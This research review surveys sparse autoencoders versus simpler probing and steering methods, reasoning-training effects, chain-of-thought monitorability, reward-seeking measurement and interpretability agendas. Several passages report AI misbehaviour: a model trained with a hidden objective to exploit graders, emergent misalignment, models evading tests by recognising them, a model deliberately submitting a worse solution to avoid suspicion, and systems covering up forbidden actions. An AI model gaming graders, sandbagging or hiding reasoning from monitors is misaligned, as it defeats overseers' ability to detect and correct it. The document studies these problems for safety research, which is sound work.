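Selecting better sparse features for steering can also require a simpler method, such as a linear probe. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour weren't the most effective set, and suggests adding latents that point in a similar direction to a linear probe. Anyone who has trained that probe already has labelled data, so they could try steering with a difference in means first.

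### Why CLaS-Bench can't isolate the cause

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in each of 32 languages. The score combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant. On average, steering with a difference in means scored 84.5, prompting scored 67.7, and the SAE version of the difference in means scored 42.3.

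The SAE version subtracts average latent strengths instead of average activations. Since an activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, the two versions are closely related:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = D\,\Delta\mathbf{z} + \Delta\mathbf{e}$$

Here $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ is the average difference in activations between the two languages, $\Delta\mathbf{z}$ is the average difference in latent strengths, $D$ is the matrix of latent directions and $\Delta\mathbf{e}$ is the average difference in the SAE's errors. At strength $\alpha$, the two methods add

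$$\alpha\,\frac{\Delta\mathbf{h}}{\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha\,\frac{D\,\Delta\mathbf{z}}{\|\Delta\mathbf{z}\|}$$

The SAE version leaves out whatever language information is in $\Delta\mathbf{e}$. But it also changes the activation by a different amount at the same $\alpha$, because $D\,\Delta\mathbf{z}$ and $\Delta\mathbf{z}$ usually have different lengths.

The reported settings also differ in other ways. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the 84.5 comes from layer 20 and the 42.3 from layer 25. Gurgurov and colleagues could try the plain method at any layer, but SAEs were available for only five. Lamsiyah and colleagues list a strength of 5 for both methods, while the benchmark's text gives 15 as the best strength for the SAE. The SAE's training text may also have covered some languages poorly. For Chinese, the SAE version scored 85.4 and the plain method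 97.6, but for Japanese the scores were 10.0 and 84.6.

The benchmark therefore shows that one complete procedure beat another, but not that describing activations with latents caused the worse result. Layer 20 does have an SAE, so researchers could compare the two methods there with vectors of equal length. If a large gap remained, the likely cause would be the information lost in the SAE's error.

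### The argument for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that researchers had been testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, someone names the concept first. Simpler methods have an advantage there, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about the concept than the original activation, and chat models are already extensively trained to follow prompts. SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts, because they can produce a list of candidates that nobody has named, which a linear probe can't do.

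Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. A detector built on a latent that misses a third of harmful prompts will miss them too. But if researchers only use that latent to get the idea that harmful prompts matter, they can test the idea without the SAE by labeling new prompts directly.

The best evidence that sparse features help comes from Movva and colleagues' study of news headlines. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, picked latents that predicted how much attention headlines received, and turned the latents' descriptions into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas, using topic models or counting phrases, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. The study compared SAEs with real alternatives, but it used them to study what readers click on rather than what a language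 model computes.

An SAE also helped in Anthropic's research on how a model writes rhymes. At the end of a line about a carrot, the model already had an active latent for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. This suggested that the model plans ahead, which a probe can then test.

Claims that SAEs aid discovery also need to be tested against strong alternatives. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find that only their harmless prompts contained questions, an accidental difference that a probe could have exploited. They corrected it before comparing the methods, so the SAE indirectly improved the linear probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in another dataset by inspecting SAE latents, but then showed that a linear probe could have led them to it. They checked which tokens in ordinary text activated the probe most and saw that it relied on punctuation.

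Kantamneni and colleagues tested an SAE latent on a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. About 25% of the labels were wrong, judged by the majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the dataset's labels. The SAE was trained without those labels, so it could not learn their errors.

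### What simpler methods would have found in four cases

In 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. Sam Marks, who worked on the exercise, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. This simpler method requires access to the data, and it would be much less useful if the objective arose from rewards and no document described it.

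A second case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, traced this partly to one latent in GPT-4o that steered the original model towards misalignment more effectively than any other. In pretraining documents, this latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent.

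Subtracting the model's average activations before the training from its average activations afterwards would probably have given a direction for detecting or steering the change. The equation for CLaS-Bench applies, with the two models in place of the two languages. An SAE splits most of that difference into parts with descriptions, and the descriptions are what connected the behaviour to villains' speech in the pretraining text.

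This method still depends partly on what researchers expect to find. In a follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers took the 200 latents that increased most and the 200 that decreased most in each field of training data. They then selected from these by hand, giving priority to latents whose descriptions mentioned such things as harm, manipulation, mockery or refusal. That procedure could miss a cause whose description sounded harmless.

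Researchers can also use SAEs to compare models when they don't suspect misbehavior. Peng and colleagues describe a study that found that a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was better than the 7-billion-parameter version at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Few people would think to test for that. But a language model might also have found the difference by reading both models' answers side by side, without access to either model's activations.

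The fourth case is recent system cards, the reports companies publish about new models. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that Anthropic's researchers usually start with transcripts of worrying behaviour, then look for important features in them, such as distress or awareness of being tested. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. A difference in means over the same prompts would have provided a direction to monitor, but not a breakdown into separate features. The researchers had also already found the behaviour by reading the transcripts, so the features mainly helped to explain it.

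The number of features makes this work slow. If 50 latents are active per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50,000 latent activations, many of them for syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, which leaves 50 active latents per turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged these latents the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use them to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary latents.

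In one example, a model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the most active latent in the averaged SAE relates to wrong answers to number puzzles. Anyone who reads the answer can see it is wrong, so the method would be more valuable if it revealed something that isn't in the text.

Descriptions can also mislead auditors about which features matter. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, assembled ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one feature per group changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify that feature, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5 on average. Using the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, Opus scored 0.446, barely better than chance. Information about which later features each one affects improved the score to 0.355. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 had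 an opportunity for blackmail, only one of several "desperation" features made it blackmail. Auditors therefore have to test features individually instead of relying on their labels.

### What a fair comparison must match

Several of these results changed when one method gained an advantage that the other already had. AxBench's SAE improved with labelled examples, and Google DeepMind's improved with chat data. In the study of 113 datasets, most of the SAE's gains disappeared once the linear probe could also use every token. A fair comparison therefore uses the same labels, similar training text and the same number of candidate settings for both methods, and tests them on new examples.

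Even then, a better score could come from how researchers choose latents or decide when to intervene. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose testing every dictionary with every selection rule, under both constant and conditional steering, and comparing the results with plain directions. When the task is discovery, each method should also get the same working time and the same access to the model and its training data. Otherwise, a team that spends a week reading latents may beat a team that spends an hour reading answers only because it worked longer.

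Labeled examples are now very cheap for any concept that a language model can illustrate. Each synthetic example in AxBench cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 training examples for one concept cost less than a cent. At that price, examples for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. An SAE is worth its much larger initial cost only if researchers can use it to answer questions that they can't answer with such labels.

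The compute needed to check whether an SAE latent is active depends on the type of SAE. A single latent with a fixed threshold needs one dot product, the same as a linear probe, or about 14,000 operations for an activation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's width. Checking a latent in a TopK SAE requires running the whole encoder, which takes about 17 million times as many operations for a dictionary the size of GPT-4's.

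| Task | Try first | When an SAE may be worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a property with labelled examples | A linear probe | To look for flaws in the examples |
| Change a known behaviour | Prompting, fine-tuning or a difference in means | When a tested latent has fewer side effects |
| Explain a change after training | Reading answers from both models and comparing average activations | To divide the change into parts with descriptions |
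| Find a hidden objective | Questioning the model and searching its training data | When the data are unavailable or don't describe the objective |

An SAE makes most sense when one already exists or when researchers can use it to study many questions about the same model. They also need a way to test the hypotheses they draw from it. Sometimes an SAE for a smaller model is enough. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can use an open model's SAE to find flaws in data they intend to use with a larger model.

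### Did the method fail, or did researchers give it the wrong job?

Smith and colleagues are pessimistic about SAEs for reasons beyond their performance on harmful intent. Other researchers had negative results with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and most successes were in narrow or artificial settings. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. Detecting harmful intent also matters in practice, so if SAEs don't isolate it, users have a problem whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE failed to learn it.

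Marks replies that even a perfect dictionary might not have won that test. The experiment assumed that classifiers using only a few meaningful concepts work better on unfamiliar data, which could be false however good the SAE is. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they became less sure of this assumption. Another commenter points out that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the labellers'. A probe trained on the labels learns the labellers' concept, while an SAE might find the model's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a prompt would be a fairer test of the SAE, because refusals depend on the model's concept.

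Marks also thinks that the division between known and unknown properties omits the most valuable use, which is when people know what worries them but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it expects people to believe, and the two could always agree in the available data. Marks and colleagues had earlier used SAE latents to remove gender cues from a classifier of professions without examples that separated gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words later proved to work well too, which weakens the example. Another participant in the discussion doubts that such cases will be common if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

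*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, is more optimistic. It calls the turn against SAEs an overcorrection, while admitting that they did not help in the author's own research. It argues that researchers can still study a circuit with an imperfect SAE if they include the SAE's error as a separate part. If the error plays a large role, that is a sign that the SAE has missed something important.

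SAEs have so far failed to give a complete and precise description of what a model represents, which many researchers originally hoped they would. The case for using them to suggest hypotheses is stronger, but they are unreliable for rare features, where safety work needs them most. A suspicious latent can start a useful investigation, but failing to find one is poor evidence that a model is safe.

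A more demanding auditing exercise could test how much SAEs add. Researchers would train many models with different hidden objectives that no training document describes, then randomly assign teams to work with or without SAEs for the same number of hours. If the teams with SAEs found more objectives without raising more false alarms, the result would support the discovery argument on the kind of task safety researchers want SAEs for.

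## What reasoning training changes inside models and in what can be monitored

Researchers can study what a model has learned from reasoning training by comparing its activations with those of its base model and by reading the chains of thought it writes.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

If reasoning training mostly sharpens existing abilities, the base model should already have the mechanisms the trained model uses, such as those for checking a result or setting a subgoal. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models by trying to rebuild the difference between them from a handful of parts.

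To find the parts, they averaged each reasoning model's activations within each sentence of its chains of thought and trained a TopK SAE on the averages. The SAEs had only 5 to 50 latents, so each latent had to cover a broad type of sentence. A language model then labelled these types from examples. SAEs this small are fairly stable. Across five training runs of a 15-latent SAE, 93% of latents matched between runs on average, far more than in the large SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared.

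For each type of sentence, Venhoff and colleagues trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. They then combined the two models into a hybrid. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. When their predictions differ, the SAE selects a sentence type based on the reasoning model's activation, and the base model generates the token with that type's vector added to its activations. The table gives the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed, averaged over the two models in each row.

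| Reasoning models | School-level problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 77% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 7 and 32 billion | 91% | 52% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 and 8 billion | −3% | −2% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1, 14 and 32 billion | 27% | 15% |

For the models trained only with reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed 76% of the gap on average while steering 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models that learned by imitation, though that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four models in the table average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones. The pass@k results of Yue and colleagues also suggest this.

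The controls support part of this. When the type was chosen at random at each disagreement, the hybrid closed only 20–28% of the gap, and with random directions it did worse than the base model. But the hybrid runs the reasoning model at every token, so the base model isn't reasoning by itself. Each disagreement shows where the base model is about to depart from a better solution.

Part of the gap may also have nothing to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one. A larger model should do better on school-level problems, so some of its failures probably came from formatting or from not knowing when to stop, which a few steering vectors could easily fix. On competition problems, the hybrid closed much less of the gap for the larger models trained with reinforcement learning than for the smaller ones. If that trend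 continues, "learning when" would describe frontier models less well than the models tested here. All answers were limited to 2,048 tokens.

### Latents for reasoning and latents for "wait"

Other studies look for individual latents that represent reasoning. Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and looked for latents that were selectively active on words typical of reasoning. Because chains of thought contain "wait", "but" and "let" far more often than most text, a latent that detects only the word "wait" would separate reasoning from other text quite well, even if it did not represent reasoning.

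Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why an SAE might prefer such words. Suppose the activation on a reasoning passage has a component of strength 1 along a cue direction, such as the one for "wait". It also has a component of total strength $b = 1$ that varies with the content and spreads over $m$ other directions. An L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ lowers every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.9. But if $m$ is 400, the varied component typically has a strength of only 0.05 in each direction, so most of it disappears. The share of its squared strength that survives is at most

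$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

which is about 5% in this example. The result holds even if the dictionary contains every correct direction.

To test real SAEs, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating words or phrases into web text. This raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination and including small effects. In the 14 main combinations, the effect was large for 23–66% of the latents.

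For latents that did not react, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected and tried to refute the idea that the latent detected reasoning. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the latent would stay inactive. None of the 248 latents passed. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down". The tests included Galichin and colleagues' SAE. There, 59–77% of the latents tested reacted to inserted words, and none of the 40 others that Ma and colleagues examined passed. However, Ma and colleagues selected latents by their own method, so this isn't a direct test of the ones Galichin and colleagues chose.

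It is striking that none of the 248 latents passed, but the test is severe. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and it might also find exceptions for latents whose meaning nobody disputes. Running the same procedure on a few of those undisputed latents would show how much weight the result deserves. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning could be spread over many latents, in which case no single latent would pass.

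Some evidence supports this more hopeful reading. Wang and colleagues removed the typical words from passages in which a model backtracks, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". Ordinary SAEs then detected under 5% of the backtracking, while an SAE trained on averaged activations detected 66%. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, but the difference suggests that the activations contain information about backtracking that token-level latents miss.

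### Why a long chain of thought strains SAEs

An ordinary SAE processes the activation of one token at a time, but a model may reach a decision over several paragraphs. A long chain of thought produces hundreds of thousands of latent activations, and the decision may not correspond to any single one of them.

Sampling causes a separate problem because, in a standard transformer, whatever the last layer computes can reach the first layer again only as a sampled token. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones during each pass, though later tokens can use earlier activations through attention. The written text is therefore part of the computation. A circuit graph for one token takes all the earlier text as given, so it can't show why the model began that line of reasoning 3,000 tokens earlier.

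Researchers can edit an activation early in the chain and let the model continue, but they must compare many continuations. Suppose an edit raises the chance that the model stops to check its work from 10% to 30%, and checking raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. Overall accuracy rises only from 62% to 66%. Researchers would need about 2,300 chains with the edit and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 46 million tokens to test one latent at one position.

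Averaging over tokens reduces how much there is to read. Der and colleagues trained their SAE on averages over whole conversation turns, and found that the improvement in its latents carried over to turns 150 times longer than the average in training. This is encouraging for long reasoning, but averaging can hide brief events. A 30-token sentence in which a model decides to cheat makes up 0.3% of the average over a 10,000-token chain, but about 6% of the average over a 512-token window. An average also loses the order of events, so it can't distinguish a model that checks an answer before submitting it from one that checks afterwards.

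Another of Wang and colleagues' SAEs predicts the average activation of a neighbouring passage instead of rebuilding its own input. Two passages about the same event often share a subject but few words, so this training favours latents that represent the subject. The researchers used these latents to find a passage's neighbour among passages with little shared vocabulary. The right one was in the top five 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the best token-level SAE. A drawback for reasoning is that the most important step may be the one that its neighbours don't predict.

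*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes a method that divides a chain of thought into steps. An encoder reads each step together with everything before it and produces a sparse code, which a decoder uses to rebuild the step word by word. The decoder also has access to the earlier context, so the code only has to carry what the step adds. This fits reasoning better than a plain average does. But because the decoder's target is the written step, the code need not include computation that left no trace in the text.

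### Written reasoning as evidence

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects why the model gave its answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its outputs and written reasoning. If a model multiplies two numbers by a shortcut and then writes out the textbook method, its chain of thought is unfaithful, even if every line is correct. An observer can still catch the same model planning to delete a failing test if it writes that plan down.

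Part of faithfulness is whether the answer depends on the text at all. The truncation test that Yu and colleagues used gives this a score, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR):

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal. In bits, CIR is about 0.36 if the probability stays at 5% for half the chain and then jumps to 95%. It is below 0.01 if the probability starts at 90% and ends at 95%.

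After reinforcement learning, CIR was under 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. One plausible explanation is that models use written reasoning when a task requires it and otherwise produce it without relying on it. This would help with monitoring the hardest tasks, because a computation with more sequential steps than the layers allow has to pass through the text. But fewer tasks require written reasoning as models improve.

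In late 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor's. The concern with Mythos is how much it could do without leaving any text to inspect. With Astra, an observer also learns less from the text it does write. Astra's estimated time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without a chain of thought suggests that it could do a fair amount of planning without writing it down.

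Many people infer that methods for reading activations are becoming more necessary, and the inference is sound as a claim about need. Suppose a monitor that reads text catches 90% of misconduct when the model reasons about it in writing and 30% when it doesn't. If the share of misconduct without written reasoning rises from 10% to 40%, the overall detection rate falls from 84% to 66%. An activation probe that caught half of what the monitor missed would raise these rates to 92% and 83%, a gain of eight percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second.

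Current methods may not meet this need. Training a linear probe requires examples of the misconduct, and the latents that look most like reasoning often track the words used in reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. Developers may also be able to keep written reasoning informative with the remedies that Yu and colleagues tried on small models, though nobody knows whether these would work for a model that can solve the task without writing anything. Some questions about a model's motives can also be answered from its behaviour, without its written reasoning or activations.

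### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior the grader rewards. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, both kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

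Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They took checkpoints from the training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which the reverse is true. They avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

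Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A late checkpoint might learn more from documents in general, which would make any belief affect it more. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues compared pairs of authorities with conflicting preferences on matters such as quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences, but the effect of documents about two other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend varied between evaluations, and these checkpoints were never released, so the results don't show how often released models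 behave this way.

Training a model to cheat on tests made it shift further towards the grader's preference. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

In the same study's evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least one in six of those actions therefore came without any such reasoning in the text. Written reasoning can, however, reveal motives that the action alone would hide. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

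### Why such traits spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about why traits spread have been qualitative. The framework quantifies the pressures so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

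The basic selection effect follows from how GRPO works. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a compact equation for it, borrowed from population genetics. Suppose a share $\pi$ of a model's answers show some trait, and their average advantage exceeds that of the other answers by $g$. Advantages average zero, so answers with the trait have an average advantage of $(1-\pi)g$ and the rest have one of $-\pi g$. Training changes the log-weight of each kind of answer in proportion to its share times its average advantage. The log-odds of the trait, $L = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, therefore change at the rate

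$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,[\pi(1-\pi)g + (1-\pi)\pi g] = 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A trait spreads if $g$ is positive, but it spreads slowly while it is rare. If $g$ stays constant, a trait that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10%. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 76 times as long.

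Across 318 training runs, an equation combining a trait's frequency before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward predicted the outcome better than frequency alone. Changing the reward also reduced misbehaviour by about as much as the equation predicted. Developers could therefore measure both quantities before an expensive run instead of waiting to see which traits appear.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It writes the expected reward in each environment as

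$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model reasons about reward, $s$ is its average reward when it does, and $\ell$ is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Training can raise all three. The model assumes that reasoning about reward transfers well between environments and local skills hardly at all.

A simplified version shows the effect at fixed compute. If a developer divides training equally among $N$ environments, and practice in one helps a fraction $c$ as much in each of the others, every environment gets the benefit of $(1+(N-1)c)/N$ of the total training. With one environment, habits and skills both get the full benefit. With 100, a habit with $c = 0.9$ gets 90% of it and a skill with $c = 0.01$ gets 2%. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to dominate.

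The essay warns that several assumptions are unrealistic, including that every answer is either reward-seeking or not. A commenter adds that arithmetic also transfers well between environments but is unrelated to seeking reward. Varied environments favour every general strategy, including the ones developers want, so the outcome depends on which strategies earn more reward.

Better graders would help only partly. If a grader rewards cheating, reward-seeking has a positive $g$, and fixing the grader removes that advantage. But a competent reward-seeker also earns full marks from a perfect grader, so $g$ would be close to zero, and training would neither spread reward-seeking nor remove it.

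## Whether interpretability will mature in time

As models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, developers need better ways to read activations. Whether these methods will be ready in time depends on how well they must work, and people who seem to disagree about the future of interpretability are often forecasting different things.

### Three grades of maturity

At the lowest level of maturity, interpretability provides useful clues. An investigator who sees odd behaviour looks at the model's activations, gets an idea of the cause and tests it with another method. Reliably detecting a specific problem, such as a model deliberately failing a test, is harder because the developer must know what share of cases a method catches and how often it raises a false alarm. The highest level is a full account of how a model computes, which would let researchers predict its behaviour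 on inputs nobody has tried.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is demanding because "most" presumably includes problems that nobody has named yet. One of his reasons for this goal was that developers can find jailbreaks only by trying them. If they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

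The difference between clues and detection matters most when a search finds nothing. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and a method flags 40% of those models and 2% of the others. A flag raises the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to 69%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 6%. If the method flagged 99% of the models with hidden objectives, the absence of a flag would lower the chance to about 0.1%, which could support releasing the model.

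### What the laboratories now aim for

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. That December, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended choosing a safety problem, finding a task on current models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if human-level AI arrives in two to five years.

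*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%, though this may not be the model's true rate, since the edit itself could cause some misbehaviour. Nanda stresses in the paper that years of work on near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

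One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking for a clear path to impact steers researchers away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Another replied that small steps produce most of the world's progress. The objection is somewhat weaker if the need for interpretability becomes critical within five years, because open-ended science rarely produces results on a schedule. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism, that a method judged against simple baselines survives if it beats them, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

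Anthropic's interpretability team changed course a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favoured research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are catching misalignment that models don't express in writing and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic science. Lindsey's reasons include less informative written reasoning and cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such cases often need to know what led the model to act.

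Goodfire remains more ambitious. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a future in which engineers trace a fault to its cause inside a model and remove it, much as programmers debug software. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, defends the goal of fully explaining how a model works. He argued in late 2025 that knowing a model's mechanism helps researchers choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that it is honest or that it is scheming. A contributor to *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that only ambitious work could produce guarantees, for example that a model reports its beliefs honestly.

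| Position | Grade | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | Detection of most problems | By 2027 |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Clues, and methods for particular problems | Within about ten years, preferably two to five |
| Lindsey, December 2026 | Detection of unwritten misalignment, and clues about causes | Now, or by mid-2028 |
| Goodfire | Enough understanding to debug and design models | Before wide use of superintelligent models |
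| Gao | A full account | Long-term research |

### Do models have legible units?

The optimistic argument holds only if models have units people can understand, AI can do most of the work of reading them, researchers can check the results, and all this happens before the need becomes critical. Researchers need much less than this to get clues from interpretability. The edit to Sonnet 4.5, for example, worked even though the researchers had only a very partial understanding of the model.

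To support the first premise, Goodfire points to orderly structure in very different models. Researchers can recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Language models represent numbers along helices, which lets them add by rotation. Goodfire also argues that models should be easier to study than living things, because researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment. Its more recent finding that individual neurons are often interpretable also supports this premise.

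But researchers may understand parts of a model without understanding the whole. Google DeepMind lists several obstacles to full reverse-engineering, and complete access to a model's weights and activations removes none of them. Models may spread features across layers, and SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Models also increasingly work by sampling long texts and calling tools, so an explanation has to cover much more than one pass through the layers.

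In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with most parameters fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that a given task didn't need. One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the right mark. The short circuit that remained detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the end. For comparable tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

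Such models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer who used them would fall about three to four years behind. They have also not stayed interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token. Google DeepMind sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for the frontier. Small ones could still be useful as well-understood examples for testing other methods.

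### Natural language autoencoders

Another approach replaces the dictionary of latents with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May. The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, in the place in its prompt where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average error

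$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction.

Language models aren't trained to take activations in place of embeddings, so an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. With this training alone, the system explained about 30–40% of the variance in activations.

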